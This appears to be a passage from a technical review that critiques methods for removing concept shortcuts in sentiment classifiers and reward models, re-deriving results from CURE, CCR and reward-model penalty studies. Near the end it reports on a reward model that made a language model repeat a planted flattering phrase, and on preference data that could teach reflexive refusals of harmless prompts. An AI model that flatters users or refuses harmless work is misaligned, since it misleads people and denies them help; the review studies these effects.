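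Style kept most of its bias under both methods and in both models. That fits the two earlier explanations of its score (opinion words and differences in difficulty), since changing the label shares would remove neither.

### Patterns in the generated text

In the example, all 240 generated reviews are negative. A classifier could therefore learn that GPT-3.5's way of mentioning food goes with complaints, while still treating food in human writing as a sign of praise. The lower scores on human-written test reviews suggest that this happened at most partly, but even a partial effect may have made upsampling less effective.

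The zoo review shows a related problem. Its new sentence comes at the end of a text about a zoo, while real food complaints are mostly about restaurants and describe cold soup or tough steak. The classifier may therefore learn little from the generated complaints about how diners complain. "Limited choices" is also a mild criticism, not a neutral mention. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the edits with only this review and report no systematic check that the other edited reviews kept their labels.

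A simple control would insert food sentences into equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so that the style of the generated text would not predict the label. The human-written reviews would still be imbalanced, but the training data would include many pairs of reviews in which adding a food sentence did not change the label.

An earlier method edits the opinion instead of the subject. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) identifies words that are probably the reason for a text's label, replaces them with antonyms, and gives each new text the opposite label. For example, "The soup was delicious" might become "The soup was awful". A classifier trained only on the original data lost 10% to 37% in accuracy on texts that people had edited, and adding the generated texts to the training data recovered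 12% to 25%.

This idea could also reduce concept bias, although Wang and Culotta were studying words. If every review had a counterpart expressing the opposite opinion about the same subject, the labels would be balanced for food, price and every other concept, and nobody would need to label the concepts. In practice, word substitution can't reverse every review. Sarcasm and mixed opinions are particularly difficult, and a review with no recognised opinion word gets no counterpart.

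### Removing the concept from the representation

In CURE, Kocak and colleagues keep a pre-trained network fixed and train several small networks on the vector it produces for each text.

The first is a concept classifier, which learns to predict a text's concept from the vector. Next comes a content extractor, which changes the vector so that the concept classifier can no longer tell. With five possible concepts, the ideal result would be a 20% probability for each. An extractor could achieve this by turning every text into the same vector, which would also destroy the writer's opinion. To prevent that, a reversal network tries to reconstruct the original vector x from the changed one, and the extractor is penalised for whatever it can't recover:

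extractor's loss = concept loss + λ × ‖reversal(extractor(x)) − x‖²

The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from an even spread, and λ sets the importance of preserving information. The extractor and the reversal network train in turns. Removing the concept conflicts to some extent with preserving information, because a perfect reconstruction of x would include its concept.

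The last component, a debiasing module, maps both the original vector and the changed one into a new space. To remove a shortcut, training pushes the two results to point in similar directions:

removal loss = max(0, 1 − cosine similarity − M)

The margin M sets how much of the concept may remain. At M = 0, the two results must point in exactly the same direction. At M = 0.3, the penalty stops once their similarity reaches 0.7. A final classifier then learns to predict the sentiment from the module's output.

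The extractor only has to make one fixed classifier uncertain about the concept, so a new classifier trained on the changed vectors might still detect it. Kocak and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the fixed classifier's uncertainty shows that no learnable information about the concept is left. Training a new classifier would be an easy check, but they don't report doing so.

The reversal network seems to matter. Without it, RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp reviews about new subjects fell from 91.50% to 79.75%, below the 89.25% it reached with ordinary fine-tuning. But for MPNet, a similar pre-trained model, the effect was only half a percentage point.

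CURE adds about 2% to RoBERTa's parameters and hardly affects the time needed to classify a review. Training takes about 59 milliseconds per text, compared with 11 for ordinary fine-tuning and over 600 for RAZOR, which uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite the training texts. CURE needs a concept label for every training text, although Kocak and colleagues call it unsupervised. They got the labels from GPT-4o and had people rate the accuracy of ten from each dataset. All the Yelp ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, but only 70% of the IMDB ratings were.

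### How strong the evidence for CURE is

The main test used reviews about concepts that were absent from the training set, the "group B" described earlier.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CURE | F1, ordinary | F1, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 81.67 | 84.00 | 82.20 | 84.36 |
| IMDB, MPNet | 79.33 | 81.50 | 80.19 | 81.22 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 78.83 | 83.50 | 74.85 | 84.51 |
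| Yelp, DistilBERT | 89.75 | 92.00 | 90.44 | 92.12 |
| Yelp, MPNet | 89.00 | 90.75 | 88.30 | 90.68 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 89.25 | 91.50 | 89.64 | 91.33 |

Kocak and colleagues claim F1 gains of 10 points on IMDB and 2 on Yelp. The Yelp figure is typical of the three models, but the IMDB figure comes only from RoBERTa. On IMDB, DistilBERT gained 2.2 points and MPNet gained 1.0.

Even for RoBERTa, most of the 10 points reflect a change in which label the model favours. F1 here appears to be calculated for the positive class, because some values are higher than the accuracy, which wouldn't happen with an average over two equally common classes. If P is the share of positive reviews that the model gets right, then on a balanced test set:

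F1 = P / (P + 1 − accuracy)

Solving for P shows that ordinary RoBERTa classified about 63% of positive reviews and 95% of negative ones correctly, compared with about 90% and 77% with CURE. The model went from favouring negative predictions to favouring positive ones, which raises F1 for the positive class. F1 for the negative class would have risen only from about 81.7 to 82.4, so the 4.7-point gain in accuracy is a fairer summary of the improvement.

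The test sets also seem small. Every accuracy in the table corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 600 for IMDB and out of 400 for Yelp, so a gain of 2.25 points on Yelp would be nine reviews. A difference that size is about one standard error if the two models' errors are independent. Accuracy improved in all six comparisons, which makes a real effect more likely, though the three models were tested on the same reviews.

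Kocak and colleagues compared CURE with two weak baselines, focal loss and RAZOR, which they acknowledge address biases in labels or words, not in concepts. Focal loss gives hard examples more weight and is mainly meant for unbalanced labels, but the labels here were balanced. CURE scored 2.2 to 4.2 points higher than the best alternative on IMDB and 0 to 2 points higher on Yelp. It was not tested against Zhou and colleagues' upsampling, its most obvious competitor, or Chew and colleagues' regularisation. Ordinary DistilBERT also scored only 84% on familiar IMDB reviews, compared with 88% to 92% in Zhou and colleagues' study, although the training data differed.

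A larger problem is that accuracy on new subjects doesn't measure how much a model relies on any particular concept. The gains could come just from CURE's extra layers helping the model generalise.

### Reweighting without concept labels

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024; presented at NAACL 2025) proposes the Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR), which needs no concept labels. CCR first fine-tunes BERT with an added layer of 128 or 150 numbers, called features, and penalises correlations between them to try to separate genuine and spurious evidence into different features.

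It then freezes everything except the output layer and retrains that layer with two changes. One gives more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. If the model classified 90% of negative reviews correctly, each misclassified negative review counts nine times as much as each correctly classified one. The reasoning is that a model with a food shortcut will mostly fail on food complaints, so its errors can be used to find the minority group. This works only if the model still makes errors on its training data and those errors come from the shortcut, not from reviews that are hard for other reasons.

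The other change favours features that are both necessary and sufficient for the correct prediction. The method sets each feature to zero in turn and estimates its importance from a lower bound, which in its standard form is:

max[0, P(correct label with the feature) − P(correct label without it)]

Although described in causal terms, this measures what the classifier uses, not what makes a review positive. On biased training data, a food feature also raises the probability of the correct label for most reviews. The weights should make such a feature less useful because they give food complaints more influence. The two changes worked better together in a test with planted writing styles. Accuracy in the worst group was 85.0% with ordinary training, 85.8% with feature selection alone, 85.7% with the weights alone and 88.7% with the full method.

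Zhou and Zhu tested CCR directly on concept bias in a small experiment, using a two-label version of the beer reviews described earlier. The cue was the subject of the added text. Only 65 of the 1,235 training reviews paired a high palate rating with text about appearance.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4 | 90.0 |
| JTT, which retrains with more weight on errors | 95.5 | 90.0 |
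| AFR, which does so for the last layer only | 95.1 | 92.0 |
| CCR | 95.3 | 93.0 |

CCR improved worst-group accuracy by 3 points, measured in a single training run. Zhou and Zhu's analysis of 200 test reviews supports this result. They used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words of the text, and words about aroma and appearance had about one eighth as much influence in CCR as in ordinary fine-tuning. However, SHAP results don't closely track worst-group accuracy. AFR also improved accuracy in the worst group, but those words influenced its predictions almost as much as they influenced the ordinary model's.

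They also tested CCR on CivilComments, a large set of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. This ordinary dataset has concept bias, because about 16% of the training comments that mention a demographic identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. CCR raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 70.7%, about the same as two methods that, unlike CCR, use group labels (69.9% and 70.1%). But worst-group accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to identity. For example, if the worst group consists of toxic comments, a model that labels more comments toxic overall will do better on it.

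### When removing a shortcut costs accuracy

CCR's gain on CivilComments came with a drop in average accuracy from 92.6% to 90.0%. On MNLI, where the shortcut is an association between negation and contradiction, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 75.2% and average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.7%. Average accuracy fell little or not at all on the two small datasets with planted cues.

This leads to an objection to all these methods. If future reviews resemble the training data, a concept that predicts the label there will keep predicting it, and removing the concept discards useful information. The first example classifier from the discussion of Bias@C shows what is at stake. It gets 98% of food praise and 80% of food complaints right. Suppose that removing the shortcut brings both to 89%, and let q be the share of food reviews that are positive where the classifier is used:

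accuracy on food reviews with the shortcut = 98q + 80(1 − q) = 80 + 18q

accuracy without it = 89

Keeping the shortcut and removing it give equal accuracy at q = 0.5. If 80% of food reviews are positive, as in training, keeping it gives 94.4% accuracy and removing it lowers accuracy by 5.4 points. If only 30% are positive, keeping it gives 85.4% and removing it raises accuracy by 3.6 points.

Kocak and colleagues accept the objection and built CURE so that users can choose. A second loss strengthens a shortcut by pushing the original vector and the concept-free vector apart:

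enhancement loss = max(0, cosine similarity − M)

A larger margin weakens either kind of training. As the margin increased, accuracy fell unevenly on new subjects when training removed shortcuts, and on familiar subjects when training strengthened them. This is expected if the shortcut helps on familiar data and harms elsewhere. CURE also beat ordinary fine-tuning on familiar reviews in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. But the paper doesn't specify whether those results come from the version that removes shortcuts or the one that strengthens them, so it's unclear whether a single model achieved both sets of gains.

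Removing a concept can also discard information that is useful everywhere, as when "delicious" disappears along with "pizza". *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) found a severe case of this in models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in a shared space. When a dataset contained several shortcuts, methods that removed directions named by a language model did worse than a simple classifier with no debiasing. They still did worse when given the correct names of the shortcuts. These weren't text classifiers, but CURE has the same difficulty separating a concept from the evidence stored alongside it.

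Whether to remove a shortcut depends on where the classifier will be used and which errors matter there. A company that only wants to estimate the overall share of happy customers on one stable website has little reason to give up 5 points of accuracy. A restaurant chain that uses the classifier to find complaints has more reason to remove the shortcut, because it makes the classifier miss 20% of food complaints instead of 11%, even if the mix of reviews never changes. The mix is also likely to change when the chain most needs to notice complaints. If the kitchen gets worse and the positive share of food reviews falls from 80% to 40%, the accuracy of the classifier with the shortcut drops from 94.4% to 87.2%.

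## Concept bias in reward models

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If the reward model learns a shortcut, a language model trained to earn high scores from it can learn that shortcut too. Wang et al. and Ng et al. each looked for concept shortcuts in reward models trained on reviews and proposed a way to prevent them.

### Recasting reviews as preferences

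Both teams used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the pairwise loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

loss = −log σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer)

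If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, its probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

For reviews, the prompt was an instruction to classify the text as negative or positive, followed by the review. The correct label was the preferred answer, and the wrong label was the rejected one.

Both answers share the same review, so a concept in the review can change the model's preference only if it adds more to one answer's reward than to the other's. Suppose that, for a complaint about a steak, a model gives "positive" a reward of 1 and "negative" a reward of 2. It then prefers "negative" with a probability of 73%. If the mention of food adds 1.5 to both rewards, the additions cancel out and the probability stays the same. If it adds 1.5 only to "positive", the model prefers "positive" with a probability of 62%.

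If "gap" is the reward of "positive" minus the reward of "negative", the loss is −log σ(gap) for a positive review and −log σ(−gap) for a negative one. This is the ordinary loss for a classifier with two labels, so a reward model trained on recast reviews is a sentiment classifier in a different format. It should reach similar accuracy and learn similar shortcuts.

### A penalty on differences in reward

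Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss if rewards are distributed differently for texts with and without the concept. They measure the difference with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which has this standard form:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are rewards for texts with the concept, b and b′ are rewards for texts without it, and k is a similarity function that is largest when two rewards are equal. If both groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty.

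The idea comes from counterfactual invariance, which under the team's causal assumptions requires the reward to be statistically independent of the concept.

The penalty has two forms. The unconditional form pools all prompt-answer pairs, while the conditional form compares preferred answers with preferred answers and rejected answers with rejected answers.

Neither form of the penalty works well for recast reviews, at least when it applies to the rewards themselves, as in the loss that Wang and colleagues print. For example, a model could give 1 to the word it favours and −1 to the other, favour "positive" for every food review, and classify all other reviews correctly. Every review would contribute one reward of 1 and one of −1, whichever word the model favours, so the unconditional penalty would be zero despite the extreme bias.

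The conditional penalty detects this bias, because correct answers get a reward of −1 for food complaints and 1 for other reviews. But when every reward is 1 or −1, the penalty only compares accuracy on reviews with and without food. The earlier example classifier has a Bias@C of 16 but would get almost no penalty, because those accuracies are 89% and 91%. Real rewards vary in size, so both forms of the penalty also respond if the model is more confident about food reviews. A more direct penalty would compare the rewards separately for positive and negative reviews.

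### Results after reinforcement learning

For each filtered dataset, Wang and colleagues trained their models in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B for four passes, using the correct label as the answer.
2. Starting from that model, they trained a reward model with LoRA for one pass, either without a penalty (the standard model) or with one of the two forms.
3. They trained the model from step 1 for one pass with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm, so that it would write answers the reward model scores highly.

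Their table gives Bias@C for the language models after step 3, not for the reward models themselves.

| Concept | Standard | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (Yelp) | 18.88 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| Service (Yelp) | −15.54 | −0.61 | −3.56 |
| Food (Yelp) | 7.31 | 0.71 | −0.86 |
| Music (IMDB) | 13.49 | 2.86 | 9.52 |
| Acting (IMDB) | −20.94 | −7.68 | −13.24 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | 20.09 | 7.99 | 12.41 |
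| Size (shoes) | −4.05 | −2.37 | −1.58 |
| Colour (shoes) | 15.48 | 2.45 | 3.93 |
| Style (shoes) | −10.16 | −0.70 | −1.49 |

The largest improvement was for price in Yelp, where the conditional penalty lowered the score from 18.88 to 0.52. Accuracy rose from 59% to 97% on one group of reviews and from 71% to 99% on the other. Across all nine concepts, the average size of the score was 14.0 for the standard model, 2.9 with the conditional penalty and 5.9 with the unconditional one. The scores clearly fell, but it's much less clear that the penalty reduced the models' reliance on concepts.

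### What the accuracies reveal about the test

The published percentages match whole numbers of reviews, and these numbers show how the researchers set up the test. The following counts fit the standard model's accuracies on Yelp.

| Concept | Correct in the "without concept" column | Correct in the "with concept" column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 64 of 108 | 521 of 729 | 585 of 837 |
| Service | 380 of 550 | 205 of 287 | 585 of 837 |
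| Food | 141 of 179 | 444 of 658 | 585 of 837 |

The totals are the same for all three concepts. The same is true for both penalised models, and for all three models on 560 IMDB reviews and about 1,670 shoe reviews. The figures are rounded, but so many matches are very unlikely to be accidental, so Wang and colleagues must have trained one model for each dataset and method, not one for each concept. This makes it more likely that they also filtered each dataset only once. If they did, the Yelp score for price is a side effect of the food filter.

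The three groups in the "without concept" column also add up to 837, and the same is true in the other datasets. Most likely, each test review counts as mentioning exactly one of the three concepts and the two column headings are swapped. If the headings were correct, every review would have to mention exactly two. With the headings swapped, the 45 IMDB reviews inferred earlier would be the ones that mention music. If the same swap affected Bias@C, all its signs are reversed.

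This set-up also explains how four of the standard model's scores can be negative even if the filter tied positive reviews to a concept. The appendix lists only training settings and doesn't discuss the signs. If every review has exactly one concept, the reviews without price are the ones about service or food. A single model can't lean towards positive on each of the three subjects compared with the other two, unless the mix of labels differs a lot between them. Each dataset will therefore tend to have both positive and negative scores, regardless of the filter.

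The small groups also make the scores noisy. The standard model's score of 18.88 for price has a standard error of about 9 points, even if the labels are evenly split, so the score is only about two standard errors from zero.

### A weak baseline

The counts also give the overall accuracy of each model.

| Dataset | Standard | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.9% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
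| IMDB | 74.3% | 56.8% | 88.4% |
| Shoes | 71.3% | 81.3% | 69.3% |

The standard model is surprisingly inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the older Llama 2 on their own filtered data and reached 98% to 99% accuracy on Yelp and 96% to 98% on IMDB. A food shortcut is unlikely to explain the difference. If it had caused most of the standard model's 252 errors on Yelp, the food score should be very large, but it is the smallest of the three.

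Something else probably went wrong in training, and PPO is one candidate. It maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, with β initially set to 0.01. With two possible answers, the ideal solution would be:

new odds of "positive" = old odds × exp(gap/β)

If the reward model wrongly favoured "negative" by 0.05, it would divide the odds of "positive" by about 148, enough to overturn odds of 99 to 1. One pass at a low learning rate may not shift the odds that far, but small errors in the reward model could still undo much of what the language model learned in step 1. Wang and colleagues don't report the reward model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether PPO caused the damage.

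The weak baseline may make the penalty look more effective against bias than it is. Bias@C is calculated from four error rates, so if all four shrink by the same factor, it does too. On Yelp, the conditional penalty reduced errors from 252 to 10. If errors had fallen by the same factor in every group, the scores would be about 0.7 for price, −0.6 for service and 0.3 for food. The measured scores are 0.52, −0.61 and 0.71, so the general gain in accuracy is enough to explain the improvement. The unconditional model made 18 errors, but its scores for price and service were three to five times as large as they would be if errors had fallen by the same factor in every group.

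On IMDB, the conditional model has the opposite problem, with accuracies of only 55% to 69% across groups. Replacing 72% of the standard model's predictions with coin flips would lower its overall accuracy to the conditional model's level. It would also reduce the size of its scores to about 3.8 for music, 5.9 for acting and 5.6 for comedy. The corresponding sizes for the conditional model are 2.9, 7.7 and 8.0, so near-random answers can account for the apparent reduction in bias.

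According to the appendix, the conditional penalty had a coefficient of 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on the other datasets. The heavier penalty may have outweighed the sentiment task and caused the low accuracy, since a reward model can avoid the penalty entirely by giving every answer the same reward. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between bias and accuracy but leave its causes to future work.

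The shoe reviews are the best evidence for the method. On these reviews, the unconditional model was slightly less accurate than the standard one, but the average size of its scores was 2.3 points instead of 9.9. The change in accuracy is far too small to explain that drop. But each of the standard model's scores has a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points, and the researchers report no repeated training runs for this experiment. It also isn't obvious how a penalty that can't detect which word the model favours would produce such an improvement.

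### Splitting the text's representation

Ng and colleagues try to remove the concept before training the reward model. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt-answer pair, and that some depend on the concept while the rest are independent of it. Their method estimates both groups of variables and trains the reward model only on the independent group.

It does this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. BERT and two small networks produce the two parts, and GPT-2 reconstructs the text from both. The loss has three terms:

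loss = reconstruction error + 0.1 × mismatch with the assumed distribution + 3 × dependence between the independent part and the concept

Only the dependent part has an assumed distribution that can change with the concept. The last term uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which, like MMD, compares distributions through a similarity function. The reward model is a small network that takes only the independent part as input and is trained with the usual pairwise loss.

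Ng and colleagues prove that the independent part is recoverable up to an invertible transformation, which would preserve all its information. They assume that the hidden variables generate the text through an invertible function and that the trained model matches the distribution of the data. They also assume that the concept has a broad influence, meaning that the probability of any event that depends on the dependent part differs between at least two values of the concept. On synthetic data built to fit this framework, the true and recovered variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

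A second theorem covers data without concept marks. It relies on several annotators who all care about the genuine features but have no spurious feature in common. The experiments use only the version with marks.

The guarantee doesn't fit the concept-biased training set well. If every positive review goes with colour and every negative one with size, the writer's opinion depends completely on the concept, so it belongs to the part that the method discards. The independent part could still contain information about whether an answer fits its review, because every review appears once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. But in this training set, an answer that fits the opinion always fits the concept as well. Like the unconditional penalty, requiring independence from the concept therefore doesn't determine whether a model uses the answer's fit to the opinion or its fit to the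 concept.

The table gives the lowest accuracy across the 11 shoe-review test sets described earlier and, where available, the average Bias@C in percentage points.

| Reward model | Worst-case accuracy | Average Bias@C |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the independent part | 0.60 | 15 |
| Trained on the dependent part | 0.53 | 40 |
| Trained on both parts | 0.55 | 42 |
| Standard, trained on BERT's representation | 0.31 | – |
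| Standard with the penalty of Wang and colleagues | 0.34 | – |
| Random scores | 0.49 | – |

The full method nearly doubles the standard model's worst-case accuracy, a gain of 29 points. Most of this gain comes from the new representation rather than from removing the concept, since training on both parts already gives 0.55, 24 points above the standard model. The split adds the other 5 points, which could be noise because the table has no standard errors.

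The split has a clearer effect on Bias@C, which falls from 42 to 15. Weaker predictions could explain part of this drop, since random scoring had the lowest bias. The average accuracy of the two versions would help rule this out, but Ng and colleagues report only the worst-case accuracy. An accuracy of 0.60 is low for a choice between two words, so the method is far from solving the problem.

This experiment is also an independent test of the penalty that Wang and colleagues proposed. The penalty hardly helped, raising worst-case accuracy only from 0.31 to 0.34 with the best of the five coefficients that Ng and colleagues tried. They used a small network on top of BERT's representation and no reinforcement learning, so the penalty might still work better when it can change the weights of a larger model.

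### Reward models for open-ended answers

Experiments with recast reviews confirm that the pairwise loss doesn't protect against a concept shortcut, which already follows from its equivalence to a classification loss. They can't show how common or strong such shortcuts are in reward models for ordinary conversations, where answers are open-ended. In the review task, a concept can affect only the choice between two fixed words. Open-ended answers differ in length, tone, caution and content, and a concept in the prompt could bias a reward model on any of these.

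A method that works on cues in the answer may not work on concepts in the prompt. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly in preferred answers. A language model trained with the standard reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The conditional penalty lowered this to 19.78% and the unconditional one to 62.64%. Because this cue is in the answer, two answers to the same prompt can differ in whether they contain it, and the penalty can detect the difference in their rewards.

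No study from 2026 seems to have reused the review tests. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention concepts among the cues that can mislead reward models, but focus on others such as length and flattery. Their method rewards answers from which a decoder can reconstruct the prompt's meaning, and assumes that spurious features are independent of the prompt. This assumption excludes the kind of concept bias tested with reviews, where the spurious feature is part of the prompt.

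Other recent tests also focus on the answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers seven superficial qualities, including length, assertiveness and flattery. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise features such as formatting or tone, keeps the prompt and the rejected answer fixed, and measures how much the difference in reward between the two answers changes.

A test for concept bias would do the reverse, keeping both answers fixed and editing the prompt:

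effect of a mention = (reward of A − reward of B, with the mention) − (reward of A − reward of B, without it)

For example, a user might ask for a running plan. Answer A advises seeing a doctor first, and answer B gives the plan. Adding that the user works in a pharmacy shouldn't make A the better answer. If such irrelevant medical mentions consistently raised A's score relative to B's, the reward model would have learned to associate medicine with caution.

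Preference data can contain imbalances that might teach this kind of shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their pattern search to RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences. In its safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred answer. A reward model trained on similar data could learn to prefer a refusal whenever a prompt mentions a dangerous subject, even if the question is harmless. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test a reward model on these data, so their result shows only that the data are imbalanced, not that a model trained on them would be biased.

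Removing such a shortcut could also have side effects that a choice between two words would not reveal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated spurious features, so suppressing one can shift the pressure to others. It cites earlier work in which two methods of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Correcting concept bias could likewise make a reward model ignore a prompt's subject when it matters, as in a medical question that calls for caution.
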